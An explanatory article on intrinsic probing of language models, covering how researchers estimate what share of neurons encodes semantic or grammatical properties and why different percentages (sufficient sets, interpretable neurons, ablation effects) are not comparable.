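# Intrinsic probing for semantic features: what share of a network's neurons carries meaning

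## What it means to say that a neuron carries meaning

Intrinsic probing locates a property of the input within a neural network's internal representation and measures how many neurons a simple classifier needs to recover it. Researchers use it mostly on language models, and they often find that a few per cent of the neurons are enough, sometimes fewer. Whether this means that the other neurons carry no meaning depends on what counts as a neuron, what counts as meaning, and which percentage the study computed. At least three different quantities are called "the share of neurons that encode meaning".

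### Representations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's representation at that layer. In the base version of BERT, a model Google released in 2018 and the subject of much of the early work in this field, the list has 768 numbers. Training produced these values without anyone deciding that, for example, number 412 should track whether a word names a city, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the numbers encode.

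Researchers usually use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a known property of a word from the language model's representation of it, while the model stays fixed. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property multiplies each number in the representation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and predicts "yes" if the total is above zero. If the probe is also accurate on words outside its training data, the representation probably contains information about the property.

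A probe's high accuracy may not show that a representation encodes a feature, because the probe may have learned the task on its own. A representation usually reveals which word it belongs to, so a flexible probe can memorise a label for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed testing for this by giving every distinct word a random label, keeping that label the same in all contexts, and training the probe on the result. Any success beyond chance must then come from memorising. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random labels. For parts of speech, which are a grammatical feature, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes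 are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the bigger probe's score is much weaker evidence about the representation.

The distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic probing comes from Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*. Extrinsic probing establishes whether a probe can predict a property from the representation as a whole. Intrinsic probing goes on to establish how the representation encodes the property, that is, which of its *d* numbers carry it and how many of them a probe needs. Formally, the researcher looks for a set *C* of at most *k* positions such that a probe restricted to those positions gives the highest probability to the correct labels π on *N* held-out words:

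$$C^{\star} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{C \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\},\ |C| \le k}\ \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p\left(\pi^{(n)} \mid h_C^{(n)}\right)$$

A sufficient set is a set of neurons from which the probe does about as well as it does from all *d* numbers. The researcher decides what counts as "about as well", and a stricter threshold gives a bigger set. Researchers don't test every possible set to find the smallest, because BERT's 768 numbers form 294,528 different pairs and more than 10²² different sets of ten. Many studies instead build a neuron ranking, which orders neurons by how informative they are about the property, and add neurons from the top until the probe stops improving. This method may miss a smaller sufficient set, so the reported sizes are upper limits on the size of the smallest one.

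### Output dimensions and hidden neurons

This literature uses the word "neuron" in two senses. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses it for any single dimension of any component's output, so a BERT layer has 768 neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses it only for units inside the model's feed-forward blocks.

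The difference is one of place. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a running vector for each token passes from layer to layer, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. An attention module adds information from other tokens. A feed-forward block, or MLP, then works on each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the standard form of the block as

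$$\Delta h = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix W₁ expands the vector *h* into a much longer list. The nonlinearity σ then acts on each entry separately, for example by replacing negative numbers with zero. W₂ compresses the list back to the original length, and the model adds the result to the residual stream. An output dimension is one coordinate of the vector that a layer passes on. A hidden neuron is one entry of the longer list after σ has been applied. Each layer of base BERT has 768 output dimensions and 3,072 hidden neurons.

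In theory, there is reason to expect only the hidden neurons to have individual meanings. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a thought experiment. If we multiply a vector by an invertible matrix, and multiply the weights that read the vector by the inverse, the model's output stays the same but every coordinate holds something different. So there was no reason to expect any one coordinate of the original vector to mean something by itself.

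This trick fails with the nonlinearity. Setting negatives to zero turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the same pair by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which has no negatives to change, so rotating back returns (1, −1). The result depends on the choice of coordinates, which means the architecture singles out some coordinates, called a privileged basis. The architecture encourages features of the input to line up with these coordinates but does not guarantee that they will.

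In practice, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, confirmed that certain output dimensions take on extreme values, which should not happen if the coordinates were arbitrary. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, because it rescales the update to each weight separately. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared the output dimensions of 12 language models with randomly rotated versions of the same vectors. Individually, the original dimensions matched linguistic labels slightly better, with correlations higher by 0.03 to 0.05 for three sets of labels about meaning and by 0.02 to 0.04 for two sets about grammar. The best rotation they found matched the labels far better than either the original dimensions or the random rotations.

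So a count of output dimensions is not arbitrary, but it depends partly on how a property lines up with the coordinate axes. For example, a property could occupy one direction that has equal components along all 768 axes. After the right rotation, a single number would capture it. In the original coordinates, each component would be about 3.6% of the vector's length, and a researcher counting dimensions would call the property widely spread.

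Percentages of output dimensions and percentages of hidden neurons are therefore not comparable. One per cent of a BERT layer's output is about 8 dimensions, while one per cent of its hidden neurons is about 31. An output dimension also accumulates what every earlier layer added to it, while a hidden neuron holds the result of one computation in one block. Even among hidden neurons, shares mislead when models differ in size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that bigger models need a smaller share but a larger number of their hidden neurons on each token.

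### Meaning and grammar

A semantic property is a label for what a word or text means. Semantic tags are one kind. In Sajjad and colleagues' example sentence, "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA", "Obama" has the tag PER, for a person, and "USA" has GEO, for a place. A word sense distinguishes "bank" the financial institution from "bank" the side of a river. An entity type marks a name as, for example, a politician's. A topic label is broader, so a label for political content covers "The Democratic Party" as well as the people in it.

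Grammatical properties concern a word's form and its role in the sentence. For example, "has" is third person, singular and present tense. "Make" is singular in "I make" and plural in "they make", but describes the same activity in both.

Much of the best-known work on intrinsic probing deals with grammatical categories such as number and tense, and its neuron counts may not hold for meaning. English nouns have only two numbers, usually shown by the ending, while there are many thousands of word senses, which can be told apart only from context. Grammatical and semantic categories also overlap. For example, the semantic tag for "receives" is ENS, which marks an event in the simple present, so part of the score of a probe for semantic tags comes from tense.

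A probe's label also doesn't establish which feature the probe has found. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a probe for politicians. If the training data contain only people's names, some of them politicians, the probe may pick out a neuron that responds to politics in general. If the data contrast politicians with random tokens, it may pick out one that responds to any person. Either neuron would score well as a "politician" neuron.

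### Three percentages that share a name

Intrinsic probing finds a small set of neurons that is sufficient for one property and divides the size of that set by the number of neurons available. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that, on average, 35 of 768 output dimensions, or 4.6%, were enough for a single grammatical property. This figure does not show what the other 733 dimensions do for other properties, or whether they hold further copies of the same information.

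Another method is to examine neurons one by one and count how many respond to something a person can recognise. Polysemantic neurons make this difficult because they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Barez and colleagues set a stricter test, requiring that changing the neuron's activation also affect the model's behaviour for each concept.

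The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition. In this account, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, which causes some interference between features. Many researchers therefore gave up on single neurons and trained sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite a model's activations as a larger set of rarely active features. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes the superposition explanation and attributes the famous polysemantic neurons to faulty architectures and weak tools.

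The interpretable share depends heavily on the criterion. Cammarata recalls a 2023 project that put it at about 1.7% by its most generous measure, and estimates that in a current model roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function. The two figures come from different models, tools and standards for calling a neuron understood. The share also depends on whether one looks at what makes a neuron fire or at the effect it then has. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at effects and found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

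Another measure is the share of neurons whose removal changes the model's output. Researchers estimate it by ablation, in which they set chosen neurons to zero, or to their mean value, and see how the output changes. Unlike a probe, which tests only whether information is present in a neuron, ablation tests whether the model uses that neuron. Tigges and colleagues report that zeroing the weakest 92.2% of hidden-neuron activations in a model's expert blocks raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. But the weakest activations belong to different neurons on different tokens, so this does not mean that 92.2% of the neurons are dispensable.

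An invented example shows how much the three percentages can differ. Suppose a researcher has established the following about the ten hidden neurons in one layer of a small language model.

| Hidden neuron | Responds to | Predicts the sense of "bank" by itself | Removing it alone changes the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | text about money | yes | no |
| 2 | text about rivers | yes | no |
| 3 | words for payment | yes | no |
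| 4 | names of people | no | yes |
| 5 | names of cities | no | yes |
| 6 | text about cooking | no | yes |
| 7 | plural nouns | no | no |
| 8 | text about sport | no | no |
| 9 | nothing anyone can name | no | yes |
| 10 | nothing anyone can name | no | yes |

A probe for the sense of "bank" needs only one of the layer's ten neurons, so the smallest sufficient set is 10% of the layer. Eight neurons, or 80%, respond to something recognisable, but this falls to 70% if the neuron for plural nouns is excluded because it tracks grammar. Removing neurons one at a time changes the output for five of them, or 50%.

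The percentages also refer to different neurons. Neuron 1 alone can be the sufficient set, yet removing it has no effect because neurons 2 and 3 supply the same information to later layers. Removing all three may make the model start talking about loans after "they fished from the bank". Neuron 9 affects the output, but no probe for "bank" would select it. A probe for people's names would need only neuron 4, and a probe for cooking would need only neuron 6. A researcher who probed for all seven of the layer's semantic patterns could publish seven results of 10% each, which together would account for 70% of the layer.

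## Probes that rank neurons by classifier weight

When there are too many possible sets of neurons to test, a researcher can train one probe on all the neurons and rank them by how much it uses them. Linguistic correlation analysis does this with a linear probe, and treats a large positive or negative weight as a sign that the neuron matters for the label. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) introduced the method on translation models in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, applied it to BERT and three other language models and found that 4% of BERT's output dimensions were enough to predict semantic tags.

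### From weights to a sufficient set

The researcher runs labelled sentences through the language model and records the representation *z* of each word. The probe has one list of weights θ for each label *l*, and turns the representation into a probability for every label:

$$P_\theta(l \mid z_i) = \frac{\exp(\theta_l \cdot z_i)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(\theta_{l'} \cdot z_i)}$$

Training looks for the weights that minimise

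$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid z_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

The sum over words is the prediction error, which grows as the probe gives the correct label a lower probability. The term with λ₁ adds up the absolute values of all the weights, and the term with λ₂ adds up their squares. Together, these two terms form an elastic net penalty.

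The penalties treat duplicate neurons differently. Suppose two neurons always have the same value, and the probe needs a combined weight of 1 on them. The absolute-value penalty is 1 whether the weight is all on one neuron or split equally. The squared penalty is 1 if the weight is all on one neuron but 0.5 if it is split equally. So the absolute-value penalty alone may keep either neuron and drop the other, while the squared penalty keeps both. Dalvi and colleagues wanted some of both effects because they expected some properties to be encoded in single neurons and others in groups.

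The algorithm then uses the weights to rank the neurons. For each label, it sorts the neurons by absolute weight and selects from the top until they account for a small percentage of that label's total weight. It pools the selected neurons across all labels, then repeats the selection with a higher percentage and adds any new neurons to the end of the list.

For example, a probe might have four neurons and two labels, people and places. The absolute weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 for people, and 0.05, 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5 for places. To reach at least 50% of each label's total weight, the ranking takes neuron 1 for people and neuron 4 for places. Raising the threshold to 70% adds neuron 2 for people and neuron 3 for places. The ranking therefore starts with neurons 1 and 4, followed by 2 and 3.

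Every label, however rare, contributes to the ranking from the first pass. This can make a large difference to accuracy. In *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*, Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2023) kept a fifth of BERT's output dimensions and set the rest to zero. Their probe for semantic tags was 84.32% accurate when they chose the dimensions label by label, and 61.56% accurate when they chose them by weight magnitude alone.

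Somebody also has to set λ₁ and λ₂. Dalvi and colleagues did it by hand, using part-of-speech tagging as the test case. Accuracy was 94.01% without penalties and fell to 14.30% when either strength reached 1, and they settled on 0.00001 for both. Durrani and colleagues automated the choice in 2020 by giving each pair of strengths a score:

$$S(\lambda_1,\lambda_2) = 0.5\,(A_t - A_b) - 0.5\,(A_z - A_l)$$

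Here A_t is the probe's accuracy with only the top 20% of neurons kept and the others set to zero, and A_b is its accuracy with only the bottom 20% kept. A_z is the accuracy of a probe trained on all neurons without penalties, and A_l is the accuracy with penalties. A pair of penalty strengths scores well if it separates the top of the ranking from the bottom without losing much accuracy. The search therefore favours rankings whose bottom neurons appear useless to that probe, so a wide gap between top and bottom is partly a product of the search and is weak evidence that the bottom neurons carry no information.

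Finally, the researcher trains a new probe on only the top-ranked neurons, and repeats this with 1% more of the neurons each time. The researcher stops when the new probe's accuracy is within a chosen threshold of that of the probe trained on all neurons, and reports the last set of neurons as sufficient. In the main 2020 experiments, the threshold was half a percentage point.

### The first results, on translation models

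Dalvi and colleagues studied LSTM networks that translate between English, French and German. LSTMs are recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, and transformers have since largely replaced them. The encoder, the half of the network that reads the source sentence, had 2,000 output dimensions.

On semantic tags, a probe with all of these dimensions was 90.1% accurate. Probes retrained on the top 10% and top 20% reached 85.6% and 87.8%. Guessing each word's most frequent tag, with no neural network, already gives 84.2%. All the neurons together add 5.9 points to that baseline, while the top 10% add 1.4 and the top 20% add 3.6. Against this baseline, the retrained probes look less impressive than in the paper's description of them as regaining much of the lost performance.

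The grammatical results are weaker by this measure. For English parts of speech, the full probe scored 93.5%, but the top 10% of neurons scored 89.1%, which is below the 91.6% baseline of guessing from the word. So some neurons in the translation models were more useful than others, but the top tenth was not enough for either kind of property.

In the same experiments, Dalvi and colleagues kept the original semantic probe and zeroed all but its top 10% of neurons, which reduced accuracy to 51.5%. Retraining on the same neurons raised it to 85.6%. The original probe had relied on many more neurons than a new probe needed.

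### Semantic tags in BERT, XLNet and ELMo

Durrani and colleagues extended the method to four models that learn from plain text: ELMo, T-ELMo, BERT and XLNet. ELMo, from 2018, is a recurrent network, and T-ELMo is its transformer version. XLNet, from 2019, is the same size as base BERT but learns by predicting words in varying orders. For each word, the researchers joined the outputs of all layers into one long list, and the method ranked every dimension in it together. For base BERT, which has 12 transformer layers and an embedding layer, the list has 13 × 768 = 9,984 dimensions.

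The semantic task used 73 tags from the Parallel Meaning Bank, a collection of sentences annotated for meaning. The probe was right 92.09% of the time with all 9,984 dimensions of BERT and 92.12% of the time with the top 400. The other three tasks concern grammar. Part-of-speech tagging labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, and chunking marks where phrases begin and continue. CCG supertagging gives each word a detailed label for how it combines with its neighbours, for example as a verb that still needs an object.

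| Task | About | Labels | BERT | XLNet | T-ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic tagging | meaning | 73 | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 716 (10%) | 307 (10%) |
| Part-of-speech tagging | grammar | 44 | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 430 (6%) | 368 (12%) |
| Chunking | grammar | 22 | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) | 860 (12%) | 983 (32%) |
| CCG supertagging | grammar | 1,272 | 1,500 (15%) | 1,500 (15%) | 2,365 (33%) | 1,014 (33%) |

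In these results, meaning is not generally more concentrated than grammar. Semantic tags need as many output dimensions as parts of speech in BERT and XLNet, and more in T-ELMo. The two tasks that need large sets of dimensions are both about sentence structure. Durrani and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of those tasks, since a word's place in a phrase depends on other words, while its part of speech or semantic tag often follows from the word itself.

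This explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differ in ways that could affect the counts. The ranking takes neurons for every label, so the 1,272 labels of CCG supertagging could bring in many neurons early. The search also resulted in much lighter penalties for the structural tasks, which leave the weights more spread out. In BERT, λ₁ was 0.001 for semantic tags and 0.00001 for CCG supertagging. Chunking is better evidence for complexity because it has the fewest labels of the four tasks and still needed 1,000 dimensions in BERT.

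The models also rank differently by share than by count. T-ELMo and ELMo both need 10% of their output dimensions for semantic tags, but that is 716 dimensions for T-ELMo and 307 for ELMo. ELMo needs fewer dimensions than BERT but a larger share, because it has only 3,072 in total.

### What the figure of 4% depends on

The accuracy threshold has a large effect on the size of the selected set. When Durrani and colleagues accepted a loss of up to two points instead of half a point, BERT's set for semantic tags shrank from 400 output dimensions to 250 (2.5%), with an accuracy of 91.44%. T-ELMo's shrank from 716 to 286. XLNet's stayed at 400, although its reported accuracy is 92.62% under the strict threshold and 90.92% under the loose one.

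The 2023 article repeated the experiment with a threshold of one point and selected 5% of BERT's output dimensions, or 499. These gave 92.18% accuracy, compared with 92.11% for all dimensions. The article also found 5% for XLNet and for RoBERTa, a 2019 model that uses BERT's design with improved training. A looser threshold should give a smaller set, but this one was larger than the earlier 4%. The difference probably means very little, since the set grows in steps of about 100 dimensions and training varies from run to run.

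The denominator matters more than either. The 400 dimensions are 4% of the thirteen layers together, but they would be 52% of a single layer of 768. A coordinate at layer 6 still contains much of what it held at layer 5, so joining the layers counts related values several times, which makes the total larger and the share smaller. The total also leaves out BERT's 36,864 hidden neurons, so the result is not "4% of BERT's neurons".

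The count of 400 also covers all 73 tags together. Dividing 400 by 73 gives between five and six output dimensions per tag, but many dimensions serve several tags, so the number for any one tag can be much higher. The count is therefore hard to compare with the 35 of 768 dimensions that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found for a single grammatical property in one layer of BERT.

Retraining matters here, as it did for the translation models. The original probe for semantic tags had only 84.32% accuracy when restricted to its top 20% of neurons, while a new probe trained on the top 400 dimensions had 92.12%. A sufficient set contains enough information for a new probe to perform well, but it does not describe how the original probe made its predictions.

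### Which meanings need few neurons and which need many

The weights for each label can also show whether one meaning is concentrated in fewer neurons than another. Dalvi and colleagues counted how many neurons made up a quarter of a label's total weight. They found a couple for months of the year, while the weight for locations was spread over many. They also looked at which words activated some of the neurons most strongly. The top ten for one neuron were nine names of months and "presidential". Another neuron responded to words such as "no", "nothing" and "neither", but also to "appeal".

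The transformer models show much the same pattern. In the 2020 experiments, words that mark a comparison as equal, such as "as" in "as tall as you", needed fewer neurons than the names of organisations. In 2023, Durrani and colleagues found that months again needed few neurons, while locations and events needed many. Closed categories, to which a language rarely adds new words, needed as few as 10 output dimensions. Likewise, in grammar, determiners such as "the" need few neurons, while nouns and verbs need many.

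Durrani and colleagues attribute this to the variety of contexts in which open categories occur. The result for months could also have a simpler explanation. There are only twelve months, and most of their names are unambiguous, so a probe can do well by identifying the words, even if the network has no concept of a month. Organisation names are an open set, and many are shared with people and places, so the probe has to use whatever clues are available.

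Rare labels may also look concentrated for a statistical reason. The loss sums prediction error over words, but its penalties apply to every weight regardless of how often the label occurs. If a label has few examples, an additional weight removes little error and adds the same penalty as any other, so training leaves most of that label's weights near zero. This could explain part of the difference between "as tall as" and organisations. The quarter-of-the-weight criterion also does not test whether the chosen neurons are sufficient, so "a couple of neurons for months" describes how the weight is distributed, not how many neurons a probe for months would need.

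Top-ranked neurons can also respond to words that don't fit their labels. The 2023 article lists the five words that most strongly activate some of them. An output dimension for organisations in RoBERTa responds to "IBRD", a part of the World Bank, but also to "Al-Anbar", a province of Iraq. The five words for a years dimension in BERT are 1897, 1918, 1901, 1920 and "Alam". Five words are too few to establish what a neuron does, but these examples give reason to doubt that a highly ranked neuron has a single meaning.

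Two models may also need the same number of neurons for a whole task but divide them differently among its labels. BERT and XLNet both need 400 for parts of speech, but each part of speech uses far fewer neurons in XLNet because its labels share fewer of them. Each label can therefore be spread fairly widely across neurons even when the total is small.

### Where in the network the selected neurons are

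The dimensions selected from BERT for semantic tagging come from every layer, but layers 4 to 7 contribute most. In XLNet, T-ELMo and ELMo, the first layer above the word embeddings contributes most. For CCG supertagging, more of the selected dimensions come from the final layers, so word meanings seem to become available in earlier layers than sentence structure.

The dimensions for locations came mainly from the embedding layer in BERT and T-ELMo, and from the layer after it in XLNet and ELMo. At the embedding layer, the model has not yet combined a word with its neighbours, so a probe that finds locations there is relying on the word itself, as one would expect for "Minneapolis". Recognising a location from the word alone is much simpler than working out which sense of "bank" a sentence uses.

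These positions can change with further training. Durrani and colleagues later trained the models on tasks such as classifying the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In XLNet and RoBERTa, the selected dimensions moved towards the lower layers, while BERT's hardly moved. The selected sets still predicted semantic tags with 91.3% to 92.3% accuracy, so the information remained easy to recover even where it had moved.

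Sajjad and colleagues note that neurons in different layers vary by very different amounts, which makes it harder to compare layers by weight. If a neuron's values are ten times larger, it needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect on the prediction, which lowers its rank. But a smaller weight also incurs a smaller penalty, so the probe may rely on that neuron more, which can raise its rank. They recommend rescaling every neuron to the same mean and variance before training the probe. Without this step, some apparent differences between layers may be differences in scale.

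### Selectivity and memorising

A probe with 9,984 inputs and 73 labels has almost 729,000 weights, enough to memorise words. Durrani and colleagues tested for this with Hewitt and Liang's method of giving words random labels, keeping each tag as common as in the real data. Selectivity, the accuracy on real labels minus the accuracy on random ones, rose for BERT's semantic probe from 5.77 points with all the dimensions to 27.17 with the 400 top-ranked.

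Subtracting these figures from the accuracies gives the accuracy on the random labels, which was 86.3% for the full probe and 65.0% for the small one. Both scored about 92% on the real labels. Selectivity also rose in the other models, from 14.03 to 26.55 in XLNet, from 12.78 to 23.87 in T-ELMo and from 11.18 to 32.28 in ELMo.

The size of BERT's gain in selectivity is uncertain. The 2023 article changes the full probe's selectivity from 5.77 to 14.08 but repeats 27.17 for the selected neurons, which reduces the gain from 21 points to 13. Either gain makes it more credible that the small probe's accuracy reflects the representation.

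Durrani and colleagues also take the rise as a sign that the selection works, which is harder to accept. A probe on any 400 dimensions has only 29,200 weights and would have trouble memorising random labels, so some of the rise would probably appear whichever neurons were selected. The rise is therefore better evidence about the probe than about the neurons left out.

### What a large weight means

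A neuron can get a large weight without carrying the property, because the probe uses all its neurons jointly. For example, one neuron's activation might rise with both the presence of a place name and the length of the sentence, while another's rises only with length. The probe can subtract the second from the first to get a clean signal for place names. This gives the length neuron a large negative weight and puts it near the top of the ranking, although nobody could detect a place name from that neuron alone.

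Ranking by weight can also make the most heavily duplicated information look the least important, because identical neurons may share the weight that one of them would have had alone. If two identical neurons split a weight of 1 equally, each has 0.5 and ranks below a neuron with 0.7, although either of them alone would have ranked above it.

A recent comparison suggests that this happens in practice. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) looked for neurons that distinguish AI-written from human-written text, a property of style and origin rather than word meaning. It selected neurons both by their weights in a probe with the absolute-value penalty and by how well each neuron alone separated the two kinds of text. The two selections had few neurons in common. Both methods are reasonable, but only the second evaluates neurons individually.

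Evaluating a ranking with another probe doesn't remove the difficulty. In 2023, Durrani and colleagues compared their method with one that ranks neurons without a classifier, using each to select the same number of BERT's output dimensions. For semantic tags, their selection reached 92.18% and the other 90.87%. But the scores came from the same kind of linear probe that had produced their ranking, which gives their method an advantage. The margin is also small, and even 499 randomly chosen dimensions reached 90.01%.

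### The method on newer and larger models

The semantic-tagging counts come from models released in 2018 and 2019. More recent studies have applied closely related methods to much larger networks, but for properties other than semantic tags.

The study closest in design is about grammar. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell ordinary sentences from versions with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. They used six models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 families, with one to nine billion parameters, and joined the outputs of all layers, as Durrani and colleagues had done. They selected neurons using a probe with only the absolute-value penalty, then trained a second probe, with only the squared penalty, to do the task from those neurons.

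Unlike Durrani and colleagues, who counted the neurons needed to reach a set accuracy, Wang and colleagues chose the number of neurons in advance and measured the accuracy. Their probes still worked well on a separate set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs when they used 0.01% of the output dimensions, or about ten. The probes were worse than the model's own sentence probabilities at recognising implausible meanings, which supports the view that they detected something about grammar.

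The gap between 4% and 0.01% may be due more to differences in the task and the number of output dimensions than to larger models concentrating information more. The newer task has one yes-or-no label, while semantic tagging has 73 tags, and ten neurons for one label is no fewer than BERT's average of five or six per tag. The newer models also have far more output dimensions in total, which lowers the percentage.

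In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) applied the elastic net to the hidden neurons of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has 27,648 in each of its 64 layers, or 1,769,472 in total. The labels marked whether a part of a citation the model had written, such as the title or the year, was wrong, so they describe the model's errors rather than word meaning.

They changed the method in two useful ways. First, they used each neuron's contribution to the output of its feed-forward block instead of its raw activation. This contribution is the size of the activation times the length of the vector the neuron adds, divided by the length of the block's whole output. Using it reduces the problem of scale. Second, they repeated the selection on 20 random halves of the data and kept only neurons selected in more than 60% of them. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron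 met this threshold.

The final sets contained 224 neurons for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for venues and 30 for the digital identifiers of papers. The largest set is 0.013% of the hidden neurons. Chen and colleagues also discarded every neuron with a negative weight, because they wanted neurons associated with errors. The percentage therefore reflects how many neurons passed several filters, not the size of a sufficient set like BERT's 400 neurons.

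Grammar also remains a common subject. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) used a chi-squared test of the association between neurons and labels to look for key neurons for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in Llama 3. For semantic tags, the figures to examine are still the 4% to 10% of neurons from BERT's generation of models.

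## Probes that search for the most informative set of neurons

A large weight in a probe is only indirect evidence that a neuron is informative. A more direct method is to measure how well a probe predicts the label from a set of neurons alone, and search for the set that gives the best predictions. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues call this dimension selection. They used it to get their figure of 35 out of 768 output dimensions, but they tested only grammatical properties. Searches of this kind have produced almost no counts for semantic features.

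### Searching without testing every set

Scoring one set of neurons by how probable it makes the correct labels is easy, but 768 output dimensions contain about 10⁷⁹ different sets of 50. Finding the best set is also NP-hard in general, so any known algorithm guaranteed to find it can become impractically slow as the number of neurons grows.

Researchers therefore use a greedy search. They try every neuron alone and keep the best one, then try each remaining neuron together with it and keep the best pair, and so on. With an ordinary probe, each trial requires training a new probe. Choosing the first neuron takes 768 probes, the second 767 and the fiftieth 719, for a total of 37,175 for one property. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) gives the total as 37,893, which includes a fifty-first round.

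A greedy search can also miss the best set. Suppose neuron A alone correctly predicts whether a noun is plural for 80% of nouns. Neurons B and C are each little better than chance, but a noun is plural exactly when B's activation is higher than C's. The search picks A first, so every larger set it builds contains A, and it never tests B and C as a pair. It may then need three neurons when B and C would have been enough.

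A low place in a greedy ranking means that a neuron adds little to the neurons above it, though it may still be informative alone. For example, a neuron that duplicates one already chosen ends up far down the list because adding it doesn't improve the probe.

### The Gaussian probe

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoided the retraining by modeling how the whole representation is distributed for each label. They assumed that the representations of all words with label *v* follow a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions. Its mean μ contains the average value of each neuron for that label, and its covariance matrix Σ describes how much each neuron varies and how each pair varies together.

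The advantage of a Gaussian is that it is easy to reduce to fewer dimensions. To get the distribution for a set *C*, the researcher keeps the entries of the mean that belong to *C*, keeps the matching rows and columns of the covariance matrix, and deletes the rest. Statisticians call the result a marginal distribution. One round of fitting therefore provides a probe for every possible set of neurons. Bayes' rule then turns these distributions into a probability for each label:

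$$p(v \mid h_C) = \frac{p(v)\,\mathcal{N}(h_C \mid \mu_{v,C}, \Sigma_{v,C})}{\sum_{v'} p(v')\,\mathcal{N}(h_C \mid \mu_{v',C}, \Sigma_{v',C})}$$

Here *p(v)* is how common the label is, and 𝒩 is the height of the bell curve at the observed values. A label is probable if it is common and words with that label often have values like these.

For example, suppose a probe uses two neurons to distinguish plural nouns from singular ones, and both kinds are equally common. The neurons vary independently, each with a variance of 1. Plurals average 1 on the first neuron and 0.5 on the second, while singulars average −1 and −0.5. A new word has the values 0.5 and 1.

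With equal variances and means of ±μ, a neuron with value *x* adds 2μ*x* to the log-odds of "plural", the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The first neuron adds 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1, which gives "plural" a probability of 0.73. The second adds 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1, which brings the log-odds to 2 and the probability to 0.88. Leaving out the second term gives the prediction from the first neuron alone. If the neurons were correlated, their contributions would not add up this way, but deleting rows and columns of the covariance matrix would still give the right distribution for the remaining neurons.

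The Gaussian probe is more flexible than a linear one. Each label has its own covariance matrix, so the boundary between two labels can be curved. The probe can also separate two labels with the same average neuron values if the values vary more for one label than for the other.

This flexibility requires estimating many parameters. One label's Gaussian over 768 dimensions has 296,064 parameters, and some labels had as few as 100 distinct words in the data. To stabilise the estimates, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used a prior, starting from the assumption that the neurons were uncorrelated and adjusting it to fit the data. Despite the number of parameters, all their experiments together took less than three days on one graphics card.

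### Measuring information instead of accuracy

Accuracy can be misleading when one label is much more common than the others. In Latin, the Gaussian probe was slightly over 65% accurate on average across properties for both models in the study, BERT and fastText. But always guessing the most common label, which requires no neurons, would also have been right 65% of the time.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore relied mainly on mutual information, which measures how much the neurons reduce uncertainty about the label:

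$$I(V; h_C) = \mathrm{H}(V) - \mathrm{H}(V \mid h_C)$$

H(*V*) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing any neuron, in bits, and H(*V* | *h_C*) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the neurons in *C*. Researchers cannot compute the remaining uncertainty exactly, because the true distribution of the representations is unknown, so they use the probe to estimate an upper bound. For each held-out word, they take −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, then average over words. Apart from sampling error, subtracting this average from H(*V*) gives a lower bound on the mutual information.

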